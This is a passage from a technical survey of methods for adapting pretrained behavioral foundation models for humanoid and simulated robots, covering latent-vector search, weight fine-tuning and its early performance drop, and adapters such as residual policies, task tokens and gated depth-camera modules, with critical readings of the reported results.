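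The choice of average could change the estimate a lot. The backward-moving task above improved by 414%. Suppose another task rose from 250 to 260, or 4%. The mean of the two percentages would be 209%, but their total return would rise by only 70%. If the reported 40–50% is a mean of percentages, a few tasks with very poor zero-shot policies may account for much of the improvement, and the average gap to TD3 could remain large.

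Part of the gain may be available without interaction, since BLS also improved FB-CPR. LoLA might need fewer episodes if it started from the BLS vector, although the combined gain would probably be smaller than the sum of the two.

### Resets and physical robots

LoLA has an advantage over ReLA because it can return to any state it has visited. A simulator can do this by restoring the position and velocity of every joint. This is not possible on a physical robot, since nobody can put a real humanoid back into the middle of a stride.

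Sikchi and colleagues call this privileged information and suggest that it contributes to LoLA's stability. They tried starting 0%, 20% or 50% of the runs from the environment's normal starting states and the rest from stored states, so at least half of the runs in every version used resets that a robot couldn't perform. LoLA could start every run from a standing position instead, but their results do not show how well that would work. It would at least take longer, because a behavior that appears late in an episode would affect the returns only if the runs were long.

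ReLA learns from ordinary episodes, so it could in principle run on a physical robot. Its early drop in performance is a bigger problem there, because a fall can damage the hardware. For most robots, the practical solution is to search in a simulator and transfer the resulting vector to the robot.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. Their BFM adapts FB-CPR for real hardware. During pretraining, they varied the simulated robot's mass, friction and sensor noise, pushed it at random, and penalized movements that could strain the joints. The actor receives only what the robot's sensors can measure, including a short history, while the critics also receive the full simulated state.

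To adapt a pose, they used the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which needs only the total score of each run:

1. Draw many task vectors from a normal distribution around the zero-shot vector.
2. Run each policy in the simulator and add up its reward, minus penalties for unsafe movement.
3. Keep the best few percent and fit a new normal distribution to them.
4. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

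The robot was tested standing on one leg with an extra 4 kg attached to its torso. With the zero-shot vector, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. With the adapted vector, it stood for more than 15 seconds. Regression could not have made this correction, because the weight changes the robot's dynamics but not the reward for each state. Latent search can respond to changes in either dynamics or reward because it measures the resulting return.

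However, CEM also had a more exact objective. The zero-shot vector was inferred from the target pose alone, whereas CEM was also rewarded for keeping the right foot more than 15 cm off the ground without touching anything. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the better task description rather than from adjusting to the weight. A test with the same objective and no extra weight would have separated these two effects.

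The other case was a leap on a surface with altered friction. A leap needs different behavior at takeoff and landing, so Li and colleagues optimized a sequence of task vectors instead of one. They began with the sequence the BFM infers from a recorded leap, then tested 2,048 random variations of it in each of six rounds, gradually making the variations smaller. The error in following the recorded motion fell by about 29%.

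Li and colleagues describe this as few-shot adaptation but do not report how much interaction time either search took. A separate simulation experiment, which may indicate the scale, ran CEM for 20 rounds with 1,024 task vectors each, or 20,480 candidates. If each candidate ran for a 10-second episode, that would be about 57 hours of simulated movement. A simulator can run a thousand copies in parallel, but one physical robot would need more than two days for a single pose, not counting falls. The researchers also tried 20 combinations of settings, running each search three times, and reported the best combination. Including all these runs would multiply the total by 60.

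In that experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with task vectors of 32 to 1,024 dimensions. The average zero-shot reward score rose from 214 at 32 dimensions to 307 at 512, then fell to 252 at 1,024. The largest model did especially badly at moving sideways and backward. After the CEM search, it matched or beat the models with 32 and 256 dimensions on the selected tasks. The model therefore contained good policies that regression had failed to find, as BLS showed for large HILP models.

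### Searching with a population

CEM and LoLA sample around a single center, so they can get stuck where every nearby vector is worse but a distant one is better. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) found evidence of such local optima. Its method, BFM-QD, keeps a grid of up to 2,500 task vectors sorted by behavior, for example by how often each of a walker's feet touches the ground. A new vector replaces an old one only if it behaves similarly and earns more reward. The search can therefore continue from an unusual gait even if it doesn't score well yet.

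When both searched the same space of task vectors, one version of BFM-QD found better individual policies than CMA-ES, a relative of CEM that looks only for the highest score. On a medium-sized AntMaze and a task with a cube, methods that searched the weights of small networks almost always failed, while BFM-QD kept finding successful policies. Random task vectors often make a robot behave coherently, which random weights rarely do.

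To use the rewards it collects, the method also repeats the usual regression on all transitions seen so far and moves existing vectors 2% of the way towards the result. This worked as well as using gradients from a trained TD3 critic. Bagot and colleagues found gradient search over z unstable on their small grid, probably because of errors in the successor features, and got better results by sampling vectors at random.

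Bendib and colleagues used 200,000 episodes per run, or 100 to 200 million steps, while LoLA's longest Control Suite runs used 300,000 steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair because BFM-QD produces a collection of behaviors, so a user could choose another gait if a leg were damaged. Someone who needs only one policy, though, could use that many steps for a lot of ordinary training.

BFM-QD's collection of policies also stopped improving after about 40,000 steps of pretraining, while zero-shot performance kept rising for much longer. Bendib and colleagues suggest that a BFM acquires varied behavior early and takes longer to learn which task vector belongs to which reward. If so, a user who plans to search could stop pretraining sooner. But Bendib and colleagues tested this on only two tasks, and they measured the quality of the whole collection rather than that of its best policy.

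### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the user has a simulator. If it can restore stored states and the reward varies smoothly, LoLA is the natural first choice. LoLA runs quickly, has no critic to train, and gave the steadiest results in both sets of Control Suite experiments. CEM is a reasonable alternative if the simulator can only restart episodes from the beginning, or if the robot's dynamics have changed and the user can simulate the change. CEM is easy to run in parallel but may need thousands of episodes.

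Without a simulator, the choice is between ReLA and OpTI-BFM. Rupf and colleagues point out that earlier fast-adaptation methods do not use the structure that links rewards to task vectors. OpTI-BFM does, so it is the better choice when reward labels are missing and the features describe the reward well. If the vector it finds selects a poor policy, ReLA can improve on it. A careful user would start with a low learning rate, test the task vector z regularly, and return to the best vector so far if the score falls. Saving old vectors takes almost no memory, and reloading one restores the same policy exactly.

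LoLA and ReLA both need some successful runs to learn from, and these are rare when rewards are sparse. A wider search with CEM or BFM-QD then has a better chance of finding one. If the goal is a known state g, starting from its task vector, B(g), is better than sampling at random.

Testing a handful of candidates may also be enough. Li and colleagues found that repeating the inference with different random samples of states gave noticeably different policies, including a few very poor ones. Inference from motion recordings worked better for common movements such as walking, but for crouching and turning it was better to use the robot's own experience. A user could infer ten vectors from the two sources, run each for a few episodes and keep the best.

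If several searches from different starting vectors level off at about the same unsatisfactory score, the pretrained policies probably don't include the desired behavior, and the user has good reason to start changing the weights.

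## Fine-tuning the weights for one task and avoiding the early drop

Latent search can only select a policy that pretraining has produced. To get any other policy, a user has to train the network's weights on the task's reward, usually along with a critic. The result can in principle match a task-specific policy, since it is no longer limited to the pretrained policies. But the first few thousand updates often make the robot perform worse, and every new task needs its own training run.

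### Unsupervised-to-online training

Kim, Park and Levine (2024), in *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a procedure called U2O. They started from *offline-to-online* training, in which an agent trains on a dataset labelled with one task's rewards and then practises that task. U2O leaves the task's rewards out of the offline half, so that many tasks can share it:

1. Pretrain a policy and a critic that both take a task vector z as input. Kim and colleagues mostly use HILP.
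2. Infer z from the task's rewards or goal, as for a zero-shot policy.
3. Rescale the task's rewards to match those used in pretraining.
4. Fix z and let the robot practise. After each step, update the policy and the critic on a batch that mixes old and new transitions.

Once z is fixed, the two networks are an ordinary actor and critic that start with useful weights. The choice of z still matters, because fine-tuning from a random z gave worse results.

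The third step prevents a sudden change in the critic's targets. Kim and colleagues normalize the pretraining rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a policy receives a reward of 1 per step on this scale, its value with a discount of 0.98 is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. If the same policy receives 0.4 per step on the real task, the correct value is 20, so the critic's estimates have to fall by 30. The estimates fall first for the actions that the robot takes. The estimate for an untried action may stay near 50 for longer, and the policy moves towards that action even if it is bad.

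Normalizing the task's rewards in the same way keeps the new values in the old range. It also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length, as in the Control Suite. Without normalization, performance on the walker and cheetah running tasks dropped early in fine-tuning and ended much lower. Kim and colleagues do not rescale sparse rewards.

They fine-tuned for a million environment steps, or 500,000 for a simulated kitchen, with one update per step. In both cases, fine-tuning on each task took as many updates as the shared pretraining. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after online training. The large and ultra mazes each have two datasets, and the ultra maze is twice the size of the large one. In the kitchen, a robot arm has to complete four subtasks.

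| Task | U2O | Cal-QL | IQL, pretrained with task rewards | IQL, no pretraining | RLPD, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-ultra, diverse | 22 → 54 | 5 → 5 | 13 → 29 | 4 | 0 → 0 |
| AntMaze-ultra, play | 17 → 58 | 15 → 13 | 17 → 29 | 5 | 0 → 0 |
| AntMaze-large, diverse | 11 → 95 | 33 → 95 | 40 → 59 | 71 | 0 → 94 |
| AntMaze-large, play | 14 → 88 | 26 → 90 | 41 → 51 | 56 | 0 → 81 |
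| Kitchen, partial | 48 → 75 | 67 → 79 | 40 → 60 | 74 | – |
| Kitchen, mixed | 48 → 74 | 38 → 80 | 48 → 48 | 61 | – |

Cal-QL is an offline-to-online method that pretrains on the task's rewards. RLPD starts with untrained networks but learns from both the old data, with rewards added, and its own experience. IQL without pretraining, shown in its own column, learns from the same mix of old and new data.

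U2O clearly did best in the ultra maze, where Cal-QL made no progress and RLPD never succeeded. But in the large maze with the diverse dataset, RLPD reached 94 without any pretraining, against 95 for U2O. If an agent can learn the task from the old data and a million steps of practice, pretraining adds little, at least to its final score.

U2O uses IQL on these six tasks, so IQL without pretraining is the best baseline for judging how much the pretraining contributed. U2O scored 50 and 53 points higher on the two ultra maze tasks, 24 and 32 higher on the two large maze tasks, and only 1 and 13 higher on the two kitchen tasks. Some of this lead may come from extra training, since U2O had made up to a million updates before its first online step. Kim and colleagues also took most of the comparison scores from earlier papers, though their own runs with matched algorithms generally favored U2O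 too.

Kim and colleagues think U2O works because training on many invented rewards gives the critic better features than training on one real reward. A critic's last layer computes Q as a weighted sum of features, so if two consecutive situations have nearly the same features, the critic can hardly give them different values. During pretraining, they found that these features were less similar with the invented rewards. Good features are not enough, though. In the large maze, a critic built on HILP's distance features alone scored 5.5 after fine-tuning, compared with 94.5 when the whole pretrained critic was kept. U2O's advantage over pretraining with task rewards also nearly disappeared when the dataset contained only expert trajectories.

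Fine-tuning also beat methods that keep the pretrained policies frozen. One of these trained a high-level controller to switch between policies during an episode, and another, PEX, combined the pretrained policies with a new one. This suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from the policies themselves, and better selection would not close that part.

### Faster learning to the same level

Zheng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training TD3 from scratch on two tasks: making a quadruped jump and having a robot arm open a drawer and a window. For fine-tuning, they started TD3 from the zero-shot policies of FB, one-step FB, HILP and BYOL-γ, and trained each for a million steps with one update per step.

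The policy from one-step FB was 2.25 times as sample-efficient as TD3 from scratch, so it would need about 400,000 steps to reach a score that takes TD3 900,000. It was also 40% more sample-efficient on average than the policies from the other pretraining methods.

After a million steps, the fine-tuned policies scored about the same as new policies trained with TD3. On these tasks, fine-tuning learned sooner than training a new policy but did not produce a better final result, so pretraining is more useful when training has to stop at 400,000 steps. Two tasks are too few to expect the same ratio elsewhere, and the ratio leaves out the million gradient steps of pretraining.

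### More training on the old data

A user could also train the weights further without practice by labelling the old transitions with the task's rewards. This would make sense if pretraining had left the policy unfinished or if practising on the robot were dangerous.

There is little evidence that fine-tuning the weights offline works well. Sikchi and colleagues changed only the task vector in their offline experiment, and when Jeen fine-tuned the weights offline, the results were no better than those of new models.

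The table shows that in the large maze, IQL scored 40 and 41 after offline training on the task's rewards, compared with 11 and 14 for the zero-shot policies, so labelled data can produce a much better policy before any practice. After online training, though, IQL had reached only 59 and 51, while U2O had reached 95 and 88. This is indirect evidence that if the robot is going to practise anyway, a high score after offline training is a poor guide to its final performance.

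### Why performance drops at first

Sikchi and colleagues tested several ways to update the policy's weights. Their basic version started from the zero-shot policy but trained a new TD3 critic, using only transitions from the robot's own practice. Performance dropped further with every version than with latent search, and on HumEnv all versions lost the pretrained behavior completely and did not recover quickly.

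They attribute this drop, like ReLA's smaller one, to the shift between the pretraining data and the online data. An exploration dataset covers many states, whereas the robot's first few episodes cover only those that its current policy visits. A critic trained only on these episodes becomes fairly accurate along the robot's usual path but can be very wrong elsewhere. The actor then shifts toward actions with higher estimated values, which are often ones that the critic overvalues. The robot tries them and falls, which corrects those estimates. By then the update has also changed the policy in other states, because all states share the same weights.

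A pretrained critic does not fully prevent the early drop. Its estimates may be good at first, but training on a narrow set of states also changes them for other states.

A new critic is worse because its first estimates are practically random. Most of this work uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients to a standard size, so an untrained critic can change the policy about as fast as a good one. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight can change by about 0.03 in 300 updates, the number of steps in one HumEnv episode, and a typical initial weight in a layer with 1,024 inputs is about that large. Random errors would partly cancel, but a consistent error could change the policy drastically in one episode.

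The humanoid has 69 action dimensions, compared with 6 for the walker, and small errors in many of them at once can make it fall. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the failure on HumEnv to the size of the observations, actions and policy network, and suggest that penalizing changes to the policy might help.

But the HumEnv result applies only to short training. Its 300 episodes amount to 90,000 steps, or 0.3% of the 30 million that Tirinzoni and colleagues allowed for online training. Weight fine-tuning performed far worse than latent search over those 90,000 steps, but Sikchi and colleagues did not run it long enough to show which would perform better after several million.

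### Preventing the drop

The simplest remedy is to wait before updating anything. In *warm-start reinforcement learning* (WSRL), the robot first follows the pretrained policy unchanged, so that the critic's first batches contain the states this policy visits. Sikchi and colleagues tried a warm-up of 5,000 steps, less than three minutes of simulated movement on HumEnv, but the performance of their weight-updating methods still dropped. Warm-up data records the robot's usual behavior and includes little about other actions, so the critic still has little evidence about which changes would help.

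The fine-tuning experiments used only the warm-up from WSRL, combined with either a new critic or ReLA's residual critic. On the Control Suite, the residual critic helped performance recover faster, so reusing the pretrained value estimates has some benefit even when the weights can change.

Calibrated critics address a different error, caused by the deliberately low estimates of algorithms such as CQL. Suppose the pretrained policy's action is really worth 60, but the critic estimates 20. During practice, the robot tries a worse action and learns that it is worth 30. The policy then switches to the worse action because 30 is more than 20. Cal-QL avoids this by keeping estimates at or above a reference return. With a reference of 50, the robot would keep its original action.

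The damage from such errors can be permanent. In Kim and colleagues' table of earlier results, an agent pretrained with CQL and then fine-tuned with SAC, an ordinary online algorithm, fell from 71 to 0 on one kitchen dataset and from 36 to 0 in the large maze. Cal-QL ended at 79 and 95 on the same tasks.

Calibration helps BFMs that use similar pessimism, such as VC-FB, but it only sets a lower limit, so it does not help with plain FB's overestimates.

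Retaining the pretraining data, as U2O does, helps with both kinds of error because the critic keeps training on states and actions that the robot no longer visits. The walker's pretraining dataset has 5 million transitions, so if U2O samples uniformly from all stored transitions, only about 2% of each batch is new after 100,000 steps of practice. The critic can't easily forget the old states, but it also learns slowly from the new ones.

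Every retained transition needs a reward. At two seconds per label, a person would need about 2,800 hours to label 5 million transitions. Zheng and colleagues left out the old data because it had no rewards, and Sikchi and colleagues point out that this saves compute.

### Keeping the pretrained value during fine-tuning

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Dual-Value Forward-Backward Representation*, prevent the drop without relying on old data to steady the new critic. Their method, DVFB, keeps FB's value estimate and trains a second critic, Q_F, on the task's reward. The actor then maximizes

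η F(s, a, z)·z + Q_F(s, a, z)

where η sets the weight of the pretrained value. At the start, Q_F is close to zero everywhere, so the first term decides most actions and the policy stays close to the zero-shot one. As Q_F learns, it has more influence.

The two terms need similar scales for this to work, so DVFB multiplies each task reward by the running average of FB's own reward for z divided by the running average of the task's reward. This ratio is undefined until the robot has received some task reward, so the method suits smooth rewards better than sparse ones.

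Sun and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn on four tasks. Without the pretrained value, performance declined early in fine-tuning. Without the rescaling, performance did not decline, but it improved slowly because the pretrained value was too large relative to the task's rewards.

ReLA learns only a correction to the pretrained value, but DVFB learns the whole return in Q_F and then adds the pretrained value. The return that FB can already predict therefore counts twice. If η stays fixed, the final policy is a compromise between the true reward and the projected one. Gradually lowering η once Q_F is reliable could remove this bias.

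DVFB also differs from the other FB models by pretraining without an existing dataset. Plain FB explores too little to collect a good one. On the walker, FB's policies covered only short distances after a million steps, while an agent that sought out novelty went much further. DVFB therefore trains another critic during pretraining to reward exploration. It pretrains for 2 million steps, infers z from 10,000 more, and fine-tunes for 100,000.

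The table shows average scores before and after fine-tuning on four tasks per robot. The hopper is a one-legged robot. For each robot, the last column gives the competing pretraining method that did best after fine-tuning.

| Robot | DVFB | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 686 → 852 | ComSD, 161 → 739 |
| Quadruped | 715 → 810 | CeSD, 375 → 787 |
| Hopper | 101 → 163 | RND, 152 after fine-tuning |

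The gains vary widely between tasks. The walker's score for flipping rose from 515 to 927, while the hopper's score for hopping rose only from 73 to 74.

Sun and colleagues do not compare DVFB with a policy trained to convergence on each task, but their scores show the minimum share of the gap that DVFB closed. No policy can score more than 1,000 on these tasks, so the gap on the walker was at most 314 points. DVFB gained 166 points, at least 53% of the gap. On the quadruped, it closed at least a third. Either share could be much higher, because the best possible policy may score well below 1,000.

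Fine-tuning removed most of DVFB's lead over its competitors. Its lead over ComSD on the walker fell from 525 points to 113, and its lead over CeSD on the quadruped fell from 340 to 23. CeSD did better than DVFB at running. ComSD and CeSD learn varied behaviors but have no reliable way to choose the right one for a new reward, so their zero-shot scores are low. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, their low starting scores hardly mattered on the quadruped. Someone who always intends to fine-tune may therefore have less reason to choose a pretraining method for its zero-shot score.

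### Why one experiment showed no drop

Zheng and colleagues saw no early drop in their fine-tuning test, although they trained without the old data. They suggest that leaving it out helps explain the result. But Sikchi and colleagues also left it out, and the performance of their weight-updating methods dropped sharply, so leaving out the old data isn't enough to prevent a drop.

A more likely explanation is how often each group measured performance. Zheng and colleagues tested the policy every 100,000 steps, so it could get much worse and recover between two of those tests without the graph showing it. DVFB's entire fine-tuning run lasted 100,000 steps, and Sikchi and colleagues' HumEnv runs lasted 90,000. Kim and colleagues tested every 10,000 steps on the Control Suite, which is probably why the effect of their reward scaling was visible.

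The choice of tasks may also have mattered. Zheng and colleagues did not use the point maze or the humanoid, two environments where drops had been severe. In the scene with the drawer and window, the methods they fine-tuned averaged between 6% and 19% zero-shot success over five tasks, so they often had little performance to lose. The quadruped is better evidence, because one-step FB started with an average of 645 points over the quadruped's four tasks, high enough for a long-lasting drop to show up.

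For a simulated robot, a drop that lasts less than 100,000 steps may not matter, since only the final policy will be used. On a physical robot acting 30 times a second, 100,000 steps take almost an hour, during which the robot could fall over. A user can keep a copy of the original weights and return to them if the score falls. The copy is necessary anyway, because fine-tuning for one task can spoil the policies for others.

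### Whether to keep the pretrained critic

Kim and colleagues tried transferring only the critic, only the policy, both, or neither. On the walker and in AntMaze, both parts generally helped, but the critic helped more. This fits their view that pretraining mainly improves the critic's features, though each comparison used only four seeds.

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with either a pretrained critic or a new one, on six tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The pretrained critic gave little or no benefit. On a few tasks it sped up learning slightly at first, but on several others it made learning worse. The result was similar when they made 20 updates per step instead of one.

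They attribute this to the critic having learned the values of the wrong policy. A critic pretrained on demonstrations estimates the return of the demonstrated behavior, but fine-tuning needs the values of a better policy that does not exist yet. To rule out a weak starting policy as the cause, they trained a policy to a success rate of nearly 100% and then pretrained its critic until it converged. The critic's preferences between actions were close to those of critics from successful reinforcement-learning agents, but not the same.

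This explanation alone does not resolve the conflict, because U2O's critic also starts with the wrong values. It has learned to value movement in direction z, not the task's reward. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Kim and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Walking and reaching places in a maze | Handling objects with a robot arm |
| Pretraining data | About 1 to 5 million varied transitions | 10 to 100 demonstrations per task |
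| How the policy learned | Reinforcement learning on many invented rewards | Imitation |
| What the critic learned | Values for many task vectors | Values for one task |

The data is probably the most important difference. Dong and colleagues found that a single imitation policy produces very similar actions each time it reaches a given state. A critic trained only on these actions can learn how good the state is, but not which action is best there. They confirmed that such a critic gave almost the same value to different actions. The walker's exploration data, by contrast, contains many actions and their consequences, and U2O's critic has to compare them for every direction z.

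Two further results support this explanation. Dong and colleagues tried three ways of training the critic offline to find better actions than the demonstrated ones, and none improved the final performance. They then trained several imitation policies on the same demonstrations and used each one to collect new data, which gave the critic a more varied set of actions to learn from. This method, called IPE, performed 26% better on average than ordinary critic pretraining. It did best with five extra policies, even though the total number of trajectories stayed the same.

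Kim and colleagues' results with expert-only data are consistent with this. U2O had almost no advantage over pretraining with the task's rewards, although they did not repeat the comparison of critic and policy transfer on that data.

The fine-tuning algorithm may also have reduced the benefit of a good critic. Dong and colleagues mainly used EXPO, which samples eight actions from the imitation policy, makes a small change to each, and chooses the best of the 16 candidates. Even a new critic can do little harm when most of the candidates are sensible. TD3, which Kim and colleagues used on the walker, has no such limit, so a bad critic can move its policy much further from the pretrained behavior. But Dong and colleagues got the same result with RLPD, which doesn't restrict the policy this way, so the algorithm can't be the whole explanation.

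Both groups retained data, so data retention does not explain the conflict. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, half of each batch came from the demonstrations.

For a BFM trained on varied data, the evidence favors keeping the critic. DVFB's performance declined without its pretrained value, and Sikchi and colleagues' weight-updating methods recovered faster with their pretrained critics. A BFM trained on a few demonstrations may be closer to Dong and colleagues' case. The user can check by comparing the critic's values for several actions in the same state. If the values are almost identical, the critic gives the policy no guidance. Letting the robot try a wider range of actions before fine-tuning is then likely to help more than further offline training.

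## Adding abilities that pretraining did not supply

Suppose a humanoid without a camera has to dodge a ball by stepping aside. Half of the throws come at its left side and half at its right. The policy computes each action from the robot's joints and the task vector z, neither of which contains information about the ball. For a given z, the robot makes the same movement for both kinds of throw, so it can dodge no more than half of them. Neither a longer search for z nor retraining the existing weights would help, because the network has no input that differs between the two throws.

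Unfamiliar contacts are a problem even for a robot that can see. A BFM pretrained on flat ground has learned what happens when a foot comes down at floor height. On a staircase the foot lands sooner, and the policy has never had to shift the robot's weight at that moment. Some z may, by luck, select a high-stepping gait that gets over a low curb. The regression that infers z also fails for tasks that involve moving objects, because features of the robot's body can't express a reward for moving a box and the stored states contain no boxes.

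Fine-tuning can teach the policy a new movement or how to handle a new contact by changing the weights, but a new input also needs new connections into the network. Researchers have tested several ways to add these connections, mostly on humanoids pretrained by *motion tracking*, in which the policy receives a recorded human motion and earns a reward for following it closely. Motion tracking is not reward-agnostic, so the results apply only indirectly to models such as FB.

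### Changing the weights or correcting the actions

Training only the output layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the situation into motor commands, takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Neither method by itself gives the network a new input.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) comes from work on large neural networks, especially language models. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices B and A. In *SLowRL* (2026), which uses LoRA to adjust a simulated walking policy to a real robot, the output of an adapted layer is

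h = W₀x + BAx

For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together have 32,768 entries, about 3% as many as W₀. One of them usually starts at zero, so the layer's output is initially unchanged. The low rank also limits what can change, because the correction depends on only 16 combinations of the layer's inputs.

A *residual policy* leaves the pretrained network unchanged and adds a correction to each action, computed by a second network that can take any inputs. *ResMimic* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2025) trains one such network for each of four tasks in which a humanoid lifts or carries a box or a chair. The pretrained network's inputs describe only the robot and the recorded human motion, while the second network also receives the object's position and speed. The second network's last layer starts with very small weights, so its first corrections are close to zero.

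The residual policies succeeded in 92.5% of attempts on average, compared with 10% for the base policy alone, 7.5% for a fully fine-tuned version, and 0% for policies trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in another, and some of the fine-tuned and from-scratch policies had worked in the first simulator. The comparison is also uneven because the fine-tuned network had no object inputs. This may not fully explain its failure, though, since many of the residual policies' hardware demonstrations, including one with a 4.5 kg box, also ran without object inputs.

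Even with the right inputs, the tasks were hard to learn. In some recorded motions, the robot's hand passed through the box. A robot that copied them knocked the box over, and the policy then learned to back away from it. Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a simulated force that held the object on its intended path early in training and gradually faded.

### Task tokens

*Task Tokens* (Vainshtein, Rimon and colleagues, 2025) adds the new information at the input instead. Its base model, MaskedMimic, is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. MaskedMimic learned to imitate human motion from partial instructions, such as a target position for one hand or a short text, and receives each instruction as a token. For a new task, *Task Tokens* trains a small encoder that reads the task's observations and the robot's state and produces one more token of 512 numbers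 at every step. The transformer stays frozen, but gradients pass through it to train the encoder.

A task token works much like a task vector that can change at every step. The encoder can take new inputs, so it could solve the dodgeball problem if the frozen model can already step aside.

Training the encoder updates about 200,000 weights, while full fine-tuning updates 25 million. Vainshtein and colleagues compared both methods with training a policy from scratch. They ran all three for about 120 million steps per task with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The table shows mean success rates in percent over five seeds. The zero-shot scores come from hand-written joint targets, which were not available for the last two tasks.

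| Task | Zero-shot | Task tokens | Full fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the right hand | 24.8 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Walk in a given direction | 2.2 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Walk one way while facing another | 3.8 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 32.6 |
| Strike a target | – | 76.6 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| Long jump | – | 99.8 | 47.4 | 61.9 |

Task tokens matched full fine-tuning on the first three tasks. At striking the target, they did worse than both full fine-tuning and training from scratch, perhaps because striking requires movements that the frozen model does not readily produce. On the long jump, the fine-tuned runs varied so much that each must have nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

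On the striking task, full fine-tuning converged about as quickly as task tokens, although it trains 125 times as many weights. Each task token run took one to two GPU-days because the simulator and the frozen transformer still have to run at every step.

The main benefit of freezing the model was in how the robot moved. About 100 people compared videos and judged the movement from task tokens more human-like than that from full fine-tuning in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the task. The walking policy also performed better than the fine-tuned one when Vainshtein and colleagues increased gravity. The frozen model could still follow other instructions from users, an ability that full fine-tuning impaired. For example, the reward for walking in a given direction doesn't specify which way to face, so the policy often learned to walk backward, and an extra token for the head's height and orientation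 corrected this.

### A gated adapter for terrain and boxes

*Ada-BFM* (2026) compares most of these methods on one base model and introduces another method, which adds a pathway inside the network. The base model comes from *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), in which Zeng, Yin and colleagues pretrained transformers to track human motion on flat ground. Their full collection of motion data has 102 million frames, or about 567 hours.

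Ada-BFM freezes this transformer. A new encoder converts images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, into a vector v. Inside the transformer, a vector h collects the information needed to choose the next action. In the last block, after h has taken in the recorded motion, the adapter changes it in two steps (leaving out normalization):

h̃ = h + tanh(α) · Attention(h, v)

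h′ = h̃ + tanh(β) · FFN(h̃)

The attention module uses the depth information, and the FFN, a small feed-forward network, processes the result. The gates α and β are single numbers that start at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, both additions are initially zero and h′ = h. The frozen output layer therefore produces the same average action as before, regardless of the camera input or the quality of the untrained encoder.

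The zeros also determine which parameters can learn first. The gradient for the attention weights contains the factor tanh(α), so this gradient is zero on the first update. The gradient for α has no such factor, so α can change if the attention output would make the action better or worse. Once α is nonzero, the encoder and the attention module start to learn too. Because tanh(α) starts at zero, the new random network can't disrupt the robot's movement before training begins.

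Performance can still drop when training starts from the pretrained behavior, as it did with the weight fine-tuning described earlier. But early in training, the adapted robots strayed too far from the recorded motion less often than robots trained from scratch, so they could spend more of their practice on the terrain or the object.

The researchers trained one adapter for terrain, such as stairs, slopes and curbs, and another for large boxes. Training on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards took about 3.5 hours for terrain and 19 hours for boxes. They held out 20% of the motions for testing. An attempt succeeded if the body's average position error never exceeded 0.5 m and, for boxes, the box stayed within 0.4 m of its intended position.

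| Training | Terrain, success | Boxes, success |
|---|---|---|
| Ada-BFM | 99.1% | 65.8% |
| Ada-BFM without depth images | 99.0% | 46.9% |
| Ada-BFM on a smaller base model | 78.2% | 41.6% |
| From scratch, same training configuration | 0.4% | 11.5% |

The results show that an adapter depends heavily on its base model. They don't separate the effects of model size and training data, because the smaller base model had also learned from fewer and less varied motions.

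On terrain, the success rate was almost the same without depth images. The recorded motion already shows the robot where to place its feet, so the base model mainly lacked practice at landing on uneven ground. Depth images did reduce the worst errors. In the worst 1% of motions, the largest error was at least 0.73 m without depth images and at least 0.43 m with them. Depth images helped more when the researchers moved the terrain by up to 5 cm and turned it by up to 5 degrees without changing the recorded motion. In the worst 10% of those motions, the largest error was at least 1.55 m without depth images and at least 0.59 m with them.

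For boxes, depth images raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the policy still depended on the box being roughly where it was in the recording. When the box was randomly shifted by up to 20 cm and turned by up to 20 degrees, success fell from 65.8% to 34.4%. The researchers also demonstrated both adapters on a physical Unitree G1, which climbed stairs and lifted boxes in scenes it had not trained on, but they give no success rates for the hardware.

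### How far the result applies to reward-agnostic models

Ada-BFM's base model learned from a tracking reward, so it was never reward-agnostic. The terrain adapter trained on the same reward and therefore learned a familiar task in new surroundings, which is easier than learning a new reward. Training on boxes added rewards for the box's position, orientation and contacts, and the success rate was much lower.

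The user also has to supply a recorded motion that suits the stairs or the box. An FB model needs only a reward, but its task vector z doesn't specify how the robot should move at each moment, so an adapter would have to discover more of the behavior by exploration. One could infer z as usual, hold it fixed, and train a gated adapter on the true reward. Gates that start at zero would also preserve the zero-shot policy at the start of training, but these experiments didn't test how well the adapter would learn.

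### Whether training from scratch is a fair comparison

The gap between 99.1% and 0.4% doesn't show how well a task-specific policy could do with enough training. The from-scratch policy had to learn to balance, walk and follow motions with a training setup meant only for adding an adapter. The terrain adapter used 28 GPU-hours. In the largest pretraining runs by Zeng and colleagues, 64 GPUs simulated 524,288 robots for a combined total of about 745 billion steps. If Ada-BFM's base model came from one of these runs, it had far more training than the from-scratch policy.

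The base model may also have been trained on the test motions, in which case it would already have learned the body movements, though without a box. Ada-BFM's box motions come from a dataset called OMOMO, which Zeng and colleagues included in their larger pretraining collections.

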